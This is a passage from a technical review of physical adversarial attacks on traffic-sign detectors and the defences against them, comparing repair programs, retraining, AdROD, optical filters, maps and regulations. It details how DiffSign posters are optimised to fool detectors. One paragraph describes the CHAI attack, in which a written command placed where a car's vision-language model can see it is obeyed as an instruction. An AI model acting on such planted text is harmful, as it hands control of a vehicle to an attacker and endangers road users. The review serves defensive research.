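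Within a row, the lamp changes every pixel in much the same way:

x′(r, c) = g(r)·x(r, c)

Here r is the row, c is the column and g(r) is the extra brightness in that row. A program could estimate g(r) from a part of the sign that should have one colour, such as the white field, and divide each row by it. A coloured lamp would need separate estimates for red, green and blue. The method fails where the bright rows saturate or the dark rows are lost in noise.

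Combining several images is best suited to attacks in which the lamp and the camera are not synchronised. The stripes then move from frame to frame, so each row of the image is clean in some frames, and a program can assemble a clean sign from those rows. An attacker can prevent this by synchronising the lamp with the camera, which holds the stripes still. PatchCleanser doesn't work in either case, because its masks can't cover stripes that run across the whole sign.

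### When there is nothing to repair

Programs that repair sign crops, such as SafeSign and PatchCleanser, receive no image if the detector never finds the sign. Zimmer and colleagues also used their infrared patterns, with up to 192 squares, to hide signs from two detectors. They succeeded on every tested sign, after an average of three to five queries. All ten patterns they projected onto a real sign also worked from 7 metres away.

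A program that repairs only the cropped sign cannot help when an attack keeps the detector from finding the sign. The sign is still in the camera frame, so a program that processes the whole frame could repair it before the detector runs. But a 1,920 × 1,080 frame has about 500 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 crop, and Chen and Wei's method did much worse on street scenes than on crops.

The opposite problem is a sign that the vehicle should ignore, such as an accurate photograph of a stop sign printed on a billboard, the back of a lorry or a T-shirt. The crop may match a crop of a real stop sign, so that D is close to 0 and no processing of the crop can tell them apart. The rest of the frame may show the edge of the billboard or the person wearing the shirt, and a map may show that no stop sign belongs there. This information can help a system decide whether to believe the sign, but the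 image of the sign needs no repair.

Readable text raises the same difficulty for cars that use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and can answer in words. In the CHAI attack (2026), the attacker puts a written command where the camera will see it, and the model treats it as an instruction. The image is accurate, and the attack works because the model can read the command. A filter strong enough to make the command illegible would also make genuine signs illegible. A program that removed all unfamiliar text would also remove a road crew's notice telling drivers to turn left. If an attacker put up an identical notice, the image would not show which notice was authorized.

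### Generated images that detectors read as signs

DiffSign (Ma et al., November 2025) falls between altering a real sign and copying one perfectly. It generates a picture that a detector identifies as a particular sign but most people don't. An attacker can print the picture as a poster and put it anywhere along the road. These are the roadside images that fooled two commercial cars.

The attack starts from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The attacker describes the shape and colour of a stop sign but replaces the word "STOP" with something else, such as a painted ghost. DiffSign pastes the result into street photographs, runs a detector on them, and adjusts the generator's starting noise and one of its text inputs to minimise

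L = L_s + λ·L_d

The detection loss L_d averages [max(0, T − c)]² over the detector's boxes that best match the picture's position. c is the detector's confidence that a box contains the target sign, and T is the confidence at which the detector reports the sign, so a box adds no loss once c exceeds T. The similarity loss L_s is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the CLIP encodings of the picture and the phrase about the ghost. CLIP is a model that places images and text in a common space.

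Removing L_d cut the attack's success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 0.9% in simulation. Removing L_s didn't lower it, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the pictures. Stable Diffusion generates stop signs well but Chinese speed-limit signs very poorly, so for speed-limit signs the attacker starts from a real sign and replaces the number. This raised the success rate from 14.6% to 82.5%.

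The researchers printed the pictures as 60 × 60 cm posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away at several angles. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5, the detector they used to compute the attack, reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign posters also fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. In a driving simulator, the false sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never made it stop. The earlier attack shown in the comparison worked only at close range, when the car had too little time to react.

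Of 121 participants, 21% took the DiffSign pictures for real signs, compared with 90% for actual signs. People and detectors seem to rely on different features. Without the text, only 19% of participants' answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still found one in 82% of images. The detector's rate dropped to 62% without the usual shape. When shape, colour, text and pattern were all removed from the description, it still detected a stop sign in 54% of images.

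The pictures differ visibly from real signs, so the limiting argument does not rule out a defence. But the detector should report no sign, so a repair program has no clean original to restore. It can only succeed by damaging the picture until the detector no longer reports a sign, while damaging images of real signs less.

Ma and colleagues tested five filters at various strengths: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, added Gaussian noise, median blur and non-local means, which averages similar areas of an image. They measured both attack success and the detector's performance on real signs. At high strength, every filter except bit-depth reduction stopped some attacks but not others. They concluded that none of the filters is practical on the road. Strong filtering also tends to impair recognition of real signs, as JPEG compression did on GTSRB.

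They then tested three programs that look for patches: NAPGuard, Segment and Complete (by Liu and colleagues), and NutNet. NAPGuard uses an additional detector designed for natural-looking patches. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't resemble its clean training images.

| Patch finder | Attack success | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| Segment and Complete | 58% | not given |
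| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard left real signs intact, but it apparently left false ones intact too, since the attack succeeded about as often as it had in simulation with no defence. The attack succeeded least often with NutNet, but NutNet made the detector useless, because the detector accepted only 4% of real signs and 44% of false ones. The attack was not designed to evade any of these programs, and an adaptive version would probably succeed more often.

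A fourth defence, ContraNet, raises an alarm when an image's meaning doesn't match the label the recogniser gives it. It caught the false signs without text but missed those with text, even when people couldn't read the text. Ma and colleagues suggest making detectors rely more on text, so that an attacker would have to add readable words or numbers and people would be more likely to notice a false sign. In their survey, 68% of participants thought an older generated attack with the word "STOP" was a real sign.

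They didn't test purification, but it would probably do little against these pictures. Purification uses a diffusion model to remove details that would be unlikely in an ordinary image, and pictures generated by a diffusion model have few such details. A purifier trained only on traffic signs could even make the attack stronger. Given a red octagon with a ghost on it, it might replace the ghost with the word "STOP" and output a perfect stop sign. An inpainting program trained to restore signs carries the same risk.

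### Coverage by attack and method

The table sorts the combinations by the evidence on them, whether or not the repair worked. "Physical" means a test on physical signs, and "digital" means a test on simulated or digitally altered images. "Tested" alone means the study's main text doesn't make clear which kind of test it used. "Untested" means none of the studies named so far reports a result. "Impossible" means the image the method receives lacks the necessary information, the method receives no crop, or no mask can cover the alteration.

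The only entry marked "physical" covers dirt and blocked views, which Joshi and colleagues recreated with printed signs. In their work, the filter was one layer of a larger system.

| Attack or disturbance | Fixed filter | Find and paint over | Purification | Several views combined | Masking and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker beside the symbol | digital | digital | digital | digital | digital |
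| Opaque sticker or leaf over the deciding symbol | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Edge patch | untested | untested | untested | untested | impossible |
| Dirt, wear or partly blocked view | physical | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Shadow | digital | untested | untested | digital | untested |
| Projected light, laser or infrared spot | digital | untested | untested | digital | untested |
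| Infrared film pattern over the whole sign | digital | untested | untested | untested | impossible |
| Spinning infrared display | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Retroreflective patch | untested | untested | untested | untested | tested |
| Stripes from a flickering lamp | untested | untested | untested | untested | impossible |
| Sign hidden from the detector | digital | digital | untested | impossible | impossible |
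| Generated image read as a sign | tested | tested | untested | untested | untested |
| Exact copy of a real sign | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Readable text command | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

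## What retraining and hardware changes offer, and what each route costs

Image repair can't restore a digit the camera never recorded, and a program that repairs cropped images of signs can't help when the detector misses the sign. Retraining can make the detector harder to fool, and a camera filter can keep some attacks out of the image, but both require changes that image repair was meant to avoid.

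### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes the recogniser's weights θ so that it still gives the right answer under the most harmful alteration the developers can find:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

S is the set of alterations the attacker may use, such as any pattern inside a 10-inch square. The inner step searches S for the alteration δ that raises the loss L most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If the search takes ten gradient steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, but the finished recogniser runs as fast as before.

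Adversarial training favours evidence spread over the whole sign, because an attack on one region then does less damage. Suppose ten regions of a sign together give the correct class a lead of 10 points, and an attacker can reverse the contribution of one region. If that region supplies 6 of the points, the lead becomes −2 and the recogniser errs. If every region supplies 1 point, the lead only drops to 8. But a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ in only one digit, so there is little evidence to spread, and an opaque sticker over that digit defeats a retrained recogniser as surely as it defeats a repair program.

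The training covers only the alterations in S. To test this, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a YOLO detector on attacked stop signs and compared it with three image-repair methods and their own defence, AdROD, which generates new detectors while the car drives. The table gives the percentage of images in which the attack succeeded, except in the last row, which gives mAP on unattacked photographs of everyday objects. SysAdv is a patch attack whose range of sign sizes comes from recorded drives.

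| Target and patch | No defence | JPEG | LGS | Segment and Complete | Stop-sign training | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
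| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Clean mAP | 56.2 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Training a detector on stop signs cut the success of stop-sign attacks to between a fifth and a quarter of its former level. It helped less against attacks on traffic lights and cars, and slightly increased the success of square patches on people. A second detector, trained on attacked images of people, protected stop signs much less than the first did.

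Image repair did worse in this comparison than on cropped signs. Segment and Complete, the patch finder of Liu and colleagues, did not change the success rate of any stop-sign attack, so it probably failed to mark the pixels the attacks relied on. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its design, which suits square patches with fine texture. The comparison did not include the methods of Chen and Wei or of Cao and colleagues, which did well on traffic signs.

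All these patches were digital and computed against the undefended detector. An attacker who targets the retrained detector would probably do better, as the REAP results for YOLOF suggest. Some retraining methods do not use attacks. LAMDA adds descriptions of signs to ordinary training, and AdROD also trains only on clean images.

### A different detector for every frame

An attacker normally computes a patch for one fixed detector. AdROD instead uses a group of ten detectors and generates new ones for each frame. It generates them with a HyperNetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

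Generating every weight of a small YOLO detector would take a HyperNetwork with 635 million parameters. AdROD instead keeps the detector's original weights Θ and generates a correction for each layer it changes:

Θ′ = Θ + B·A

If Θ is a 256 × 512 matrix, it contains 131,072 numbers, while A (4 × 512) and B (256 × 4) together contain only 3,072. Using A and B reduces the HyperNetwork to about 10 million parameters. The HyperNetwork takes a list of random numbers as input and produces a new detector from each new list.

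The same random numbers also determine how AdROD rearranges the image. It divides the picture into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block, with a different order for red, green and blue. During training, each generated detector learns to read images shuffled in its own way. The training loss is

L = (1/K)·Σ L_det + (β/N)·Σ γₙ²

The first sum is the ordinary detection loss of the K generated detectors. In the second, γₙ measures how similar their weights are in layer n, so training favours detectors that differ.

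The two kinds of variation work best together. SysAdv attacks on stop signs succeeded in 61.3% of images when only the weights were varied, 49.8% with only shuffling, and 19.5% with both. Adding the shuffle to an ordinary detector without any training raised the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 83.4% and ruined detection of normal objects, so the shuffle is useless as an input-side repair for a frozen detector.

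Accepting everything that any of the ten detectors finds would produce many false detections, so AdROD's continuous mode selects detections partly by how much the detectors' scores vary. Because a patch rarely hides a sign from all ten detectors, their scores at the sign's position vary widely, while ordinary false detections tend to get similar scores from all of them. AdROD keeps the confident detections and the ten weaker ones whose scores vary most, then merges them with the original detector's results.

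The second mode saves computing time by normally running only the original detector. The program tracks each object and predicts its next position and size. If a sign vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames, the program runs the generated detectors one at a time until one finds the sign.

Wu and colleagues also tested a printed SysAdv patch on a real stop sign, approaching it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Averaged over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the continuous mode and 5.8% with the on-demand mode. Adversarial training on stop signs did about as well. A car that keeps detected signs in memory would probably have kept this one from the first 8 metres of the approach, without any extra defence.

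Another test used a camera with a wider view on a car travelling at 20 km/h. AdROD's continuous mode cut one patch's success rate from 75.9% to 31.0% and another's from 71.9% to 21.9%. The on-demand mode cut both rates to about 34%. The reported percentages match counts out of 29 and 32 frames, so the samples were probably small.

The team then tested an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers AdROD would draw on the road. The best resulting attack succeeded against AdROD in 25.7% of images, up from 19.5%. This modest rise may understate the risk, since a longer or better-tuned attack might succeed more often. When the attacker computed the patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate fell even against the original detector, from about 62% to 22%. Averaging over more random draws broke the random filters that Athalye and colleagues studied,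 so the fall suggests that the optimisation worked poorly.

AdROD protects only against attacks on real objects. Its merging rule generally keeps the original detector's detections, so a poster misclassified by that detector as a stop sign would usually stay in the output. The on-demand mode also does nothing if the patch hides the sign from the first frame, because no earlier detection disappears to trigger it.

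### Filters on the camera and the headlights

Some carmakers deliberately use cameras that record infrared light. *WIP*, a 2023 work-in-progress paper by Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, reports that the Tesla Model 3's front cameras have no infrared filter, which makes them more sensitive at night. The team shone an infrared laser at a stop sign and a 25 mph sign indoors, and their recognisers misread every image when the laser spot was in the position computed for the attack. Spots in random positions caused a misreading of the stop sign only 6.75% of the time.

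A filter that blocks infrared light removes an infrared attack before it reaches the sensor. Kühr and colleagues photographed their spinning infrared display with two cameras that had the same sensor, one with a filter and one without. Two recognisers misread every image from the unfiltered camera and none from the filtered one. The display was not visible in the filtered images, so the result should not depend much on the recogniser. Kühr and colleagues expect the filter to work against other infrared attacks too, but they tested only their own.

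The filter has no effect on visible light. The team built a version of the display with coloured LEDs, and blue, cyan and magenta circles on a stop sign caused an error in every frame at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. Drivers could see that display, so the filter at least keeps the attacker from hiding the attack. Its main drawback is reduced sensitivity in the dark, which the experiment did not measure. Fitting filters to cars already on the road would also require access to each camera.

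Retroreflective patches need a different optical defence because they reflect the car's own visible headlight beam. Tsuruoka and colleagues put one polarising filter on the headlight and another on the camera, turned 90 degrees from the first. The headlight filter lets through only light that oscillates in one direction. A retroreflective patch returns that light with its direction of oscillation unchanged, so the camera filter blocks it. Surfaces that scatter the light mix its directions of oscillation, so part of it reaches the camera.

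For ideal filters, the share of polarised light that gets through is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. This is zero at 90 degrees and about 3% if one filter is 10 degrees out of position. The filters also darken the image. The headlight filter absorbs half the lamp's light, and the camera filter absorbs half of the scattered light that comes back, so the camera receives at most a quarter of the light it would otherwise get from an ordinary surface. The driver also gets half as much light from the headlights, unless the lamps are made brighter.

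In a test at 15 metres, the filters stopped every attack on a stop sign. On a 65 mph sign, they reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for a one-stage system and to 25% for a two-stage one. All the unaltered signs remained readable. The remaining errors probably occur because the patch looks dark through the filters and stands out against the sign's white background like a black sticker. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat the filters, but they suggest that combining different reflective materials might work. It is also unclear how well the method works on signs made from other sheeting, since genuine signs are retroreflective too.

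### Shutters, extra cameras, maps and talking signs

A global shutter exposes all rows of an image at once, so a flickering lamp brightens the whole sign by the same factor or not at all, instead of leaving stripes. Histogram equalisation or automatic exposure can compensate for this uniform change far more easily. Coloured light may still change the sign's hue, and a fully saturated image cannot be recovered.

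A longer exposure is a cheaper option. If a lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and each row stays exposed for 10 milliseconds, every row receives light from ten full cycles and the stripes nearly disappear. But a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres in that time, which can blur the sign. A longer exposure also makes the attack with the spinning infrared display easier, because the display needs time to complete a rotation. None of the studies covered here measured either change.

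Extra cameras help when they record something the main camera missed. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a side camera to a car in a simulator. The car approached an altered stop sign at 85 km/h. It stopped about 10 metres past the sign with the front camera alone, and about 3 metres before it with the side camera added.

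They also tried calculating the braking force from the car's speed v and its distance d from the sign, using

a = v² / (2d)

This stopped the car 7 metres before the sign by letting it brake harder after a late detection, though it doesn't make the sign easier to recognise. At 50 km/h, stopping in 35 metres takes a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², and stopping in 20 metres takes 4.8 m/s².

The evidence for both measures is weak. The team modelled the altered signs on published attacks but drew them in an image editor, and it reports only one stopping position for each version in this comparison. A sticker is also visible to both cameras, so a patch computed for several viewpoints could fool both. Joshi and colleagues put the price of a second camera at about $500.

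Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could confirm that a flat plate stands beside the road, so it might expose a projected sign with no plate behind it. It would do little against a sticker, which changes the sign's markings but not the plate's shape.

A map doesn't depend on the sign's appearance, so it can supply a speed limit hidden under an opaque sticker or show that no stop sign belongs where the camera sees one. Tsuruoka and colleagues reject maps as a practical defence because detailed maps are expensive, cover few areas and miss temporary signs. The first two objections apply mainly to the high-definition maps that self-driving cars use. Ordinary navigation maps are less detailed but cover a much wider area, and they can hold speed limits.

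Temporary signs are harder to handle. A car that always follows the map will ignore a genuine 30 km/h sign at roadworks. If it always uses the lower of the map and camera limits, a false 5 km/h sign will slow it down. Maps therefore work best when a mismatch with the camera triggers a warning and the driver decides.

A sign could also broadcast its meaning by radio, as Cao and colleagues note in their review of hardware defences. A digital signature would prevent an attacker from changing the message, and including the sign's position in the message would make it harder to replay elsewhere. The attacker could still jam the signal, and the car would then depend on its camera again. Road authorities would have to equip and power every protected sign, and cars would need receivers. The sources covered here report no measurements of such a system.

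### Printed borders that help the recogniser

Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022), put the defence on the sign. They print a patterned border that makes the sign easier to recognise correctly and leaves the symbol uncovered. The border takes up a fifth of the image.

The method first computes a border for each class without using any photographs. It adjusts the border's colours until a network, shown nothing else, assigns the border to class k with high probability:

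minimise −log P(k | border)

A second stage adds the border to real images and refines it with several recognisers. It computes a separate version of the border for each recogniser, then searches for one whose relationships between pixels resemble those in all the versions. This should make the result depend less on any single recogniser.

The physical test covered three signs, photographed from 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre at three angles. Each sign appeared in four conditions: normal, snow, changed brightness, and with an adversarial patch. Across all conditions, the recogniser was right in 47% of the 108 photographs without a border and 69% of those with one. For signs carrying an adversarial patch, the border raised correct answers from 8 of 27 to 17 of 27. The published average gain of 26.86% is higher because it compares the method with a rival border design instead of bare signs. Even on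 normal signs without a border, the recogniser was right in only 16 of 27 cases.

A road authority would need one border that suits the recognisers in every make of car. In tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a border computed for one network lowered the accuracy of each of the other three on unattacked images by 5 to 30 percentage points. Borders computed for all four networks together raised the networks' accuracy to between 98.8% and 99.7%. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that such borders also help networks outside the group, but a border for public roads would still need testing with recognisers that carmakers keep secret.

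Attackers could also use this method. If a border alone can make a network output class k, they could print the border for an 80 km/h sign and fix it around a 30 km/h sign. This is close to the edge patch of Ji, Hu and colleagues. If defensive borders became widespread, recognisers might even learn to rely on them, which would make a false border more effective.

### Whether closed systems rule out retraining

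Only the carmaker and its supplier can retrain a closed recogniser or put a repair program in front of it. Their choice depends on which change takes less work to develop, test and approve.

A supplier that owns the recogniser needs attacked images, more computing time and a new round of tests for adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained AdROD in about ten hours on one graphics card. Training probably costs much less than proving that the new model works in every country, at night and in bad weather.

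A repair module avoids that proof only if it changes nothing on normal signs. Let R be the repair program. The clean accuracy it can cost has a simple limit:

P( f(x) = y ) − P( f(R(x)) = y ) ≤ P( R(x) ≠ x )

The loss in accuracy can't exceed the share of normal images that R alters. A patch finder that leaves 99% of normal images unchanged can lower accuracy on them by at most 1 percentage point, and the supplier's existing test results still hold for the unchanged images. JPEG compression and purification alter practically every image, so the supplier has to repeat its tests on all of them, as it would after retraining.

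Developers train some modules, including SafeSign and DBLP, against a particular recogniser and may have to retrain them if the supplier replaces it. A patch finder trained only on pasted patches is easier to keep, but developers still need to test it with the new recogniser.

A carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit with the recogniser inside has the strongest reason to avoid retraining. But the unit may output only the name of a sign, which leaves no place for a repair program between the camera and the recogniser. The carmaker could still add an optical filter in front of the lens or a map check after the unit. The supplier would have to provide any other defence.

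### What the approval rules ask for

UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates in the EU, Japan and other places that apply the UN's vehicle rules. Manufacturers need a certified process for managing updates. For each update, they must check and record whether it affects a system covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official confirmation that a model meets the rules. If it does, they may need an extended or new approval before releasing it.

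New recogniser weights and a new repair module are both software under this regulation, and the assessment each needs depends on its effect on an approved function. A module that can change the speed limit a car displays therefore needs the same assessment as a new recogniser. The United States has no equivalent type approval, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance make this assessment more important. Since July 2024, every new car has needed a system that determines the speed limit and warns the driver or limits the car's speed, though the driver can override it. The system may take the limit from cameras, map data or both. Its performance is part of the approval, so a carmaker that changes the recogniser or the image it receives has to make sure the system still meets the requirements.

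Hardware changes fall under Regulation 156 only if they come with new software, but they are still subject to approval. A polarising filter dims the headlamps, which must meet separate brightness requirements. An infrared filter changes every image the camera produces, so the supplier would also have to check any lane keeping or pedestrian detection that uses the same camera.

### How much road each defence uses up

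At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. Collecting six frames at 30 frames a second takes 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres of road. If one run of the recogniser takes 1 millisecond, PatchCleanser needs 36 milliseconds for a normal sign that gets the same answer under all 36 masks. If the answers differ, it has to add second masks and may process up to 666 different masked images, which would take 0.67 seconds, or 9.3 metres.

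Wu and colleagues measured how much several defences slow a detector down. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames a second, about 15 milliseconds per frame. The table uses their slowdown ratios to give each defence's speed on this board. It also includes two diffusion methods, which other teams timed on different hardware.

| Processing | Time | Road at 50 km/h |
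|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| With LGS | 16 ms | 0.2 m |
| With AdROD on demand, during an attack | 72 ms | 1.0 m |
| With Segment and Complete | 84 ms | 1.2 m |
| With JPEG compression | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| With AdROD running continuously | 185 ms | 2.6 m |
| Purification with DBLP | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| With ObjectSeeker, a certified detector defence | 1.4 s | 20 m |
| Purification with DiffPure | 53 s | 736 m |

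The JPEG figure, which is high for such a common format, comes from compressing full frames on a general-purpose processor. A chip with a built-in JPEG encoder should be much faster.

The acceptable delay depends on when the sign becomes readable. Tsuruoka and colleagues give 35 metres as a typical braking distance at urban speeds. If a car can first read a stop sign from 50 metres, it has 15 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to decide whether to brake. PatchCleanser's worst case would take almost two thirds of that time. Six frames would take less than a fifth, and the program could then update its answer with each new frame. ObjectSeeker would finish after braking should have begun. Speed-limit signs leave more time because the limit starts at the sign.

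AdROD's on-demand mode waits for three missing frames before it reacts, which takes 0.1 seconds, or 1.4 metres of travel, at 30 frames a second. When Wu and colleagues simulated the approach to an attacked stop sign, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one and the continuous mode missed none. The simulation ran both modes at the same frame rate, but on the Jetson board the continuous mode runs at only 5.4 frames a second and would exceed the 100-millisecond limit that the team uses as a benchmark.

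### Comparing the routes

The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, and those marked mAP are for everyday objects, so small differences mean little. The delay is the time added to normal processing.

| Route | What has to change | Clean accuracy lost | Added delay | Attacks covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | New program | 1.8 points | Up to 85 ms | Faint noise, a few stickers | Digital |
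| Finding and painting over | New trained program | 0–1.9 points | 5–70 ms | Patches like those in training, beside the symbol | Mostly digital |
| Purification | New trained program | 1.3–2.4 points | 0.2 s or more | Faint noise, some patches | Mostly digital |
| Combining six views | Program trained through the recogniser | Under 0.5 points | 0.2 s at first | Light that spares part of the sign | Digital, using different signs as views |
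| Masking and voting | New program, recogniser trained on masked signs | 5.5 points | 35–665 recogniser runs | One small patch | Proof for 60% of test signs |
| Adversarial training | New weights | 2.3 points (mAP) | None | Attacks like those in training | Digital, one printed patch |
| AdROD | Additional generated detectors | 2.1 points (mAP) | Under 1 ms, or 57 ms during an attack; 170 ms if continuous | Patches that hide signs | Digital, printed patches in two settings |
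| Infrared filter | Camera | None by day, unknown at night | None | Infrared light | Physical, one type of attack |
| Polarising filters | Camera and headlights | None at 15 m | None | Retroreflective patches | Physical, one distance |
| Side camera | Camera and software | Not measured | Not measured | Attacks that affect only one view | Simulator |
| Printed border | Every protected sign | 5–30 points for unfamiliar recognisers | None | Some patches, snow, changed light | 108 photographs from up to 1 m |
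| Map check | Map data and software | Not measured | Little | Covered digits, false signs | No test |

The most useful combinations join routes that act at different points. An infrared filter blocks light that would otherwise saturate the sensor and leave a repair program nothing to restore. Software can then deal with visible patches, which the filter does not affect. A retrained detector or AdROD can find a sign that a patch was meant to hide and give a repair program the crop it needs to read the sign correctly. A map can supply the speed limit when these methods cannot recover the digit.

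Adding a repair program to a retrained recogniser is less certain to help. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained network worse under attack, perhaps because purified images differ from its training images. The developers could train the recogniser on repaired images instead, but then it would no longer be frozen and they would have to approve two new components. Such training helps PatchCleanser, whose proof covers few signs until the recogniser has trained on masked images. Printed borders also worked well with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy by 23 percentage points on attacked images and 29 on images with defects such as blur and snow.

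Both optical filters reduce the light reaching the camera at night, when retroreflective patches work and cars most need light. The polarising pair passes at most a quarter of the light from an ordinary surface, and the infrared filter then removes the infrared light that some carmakers rely on in the dark. A carmaker could avoid some of this loss by fitting the filters to a second camera used only for signs, but it would need to add that camera and software to combine the output of both cameras.
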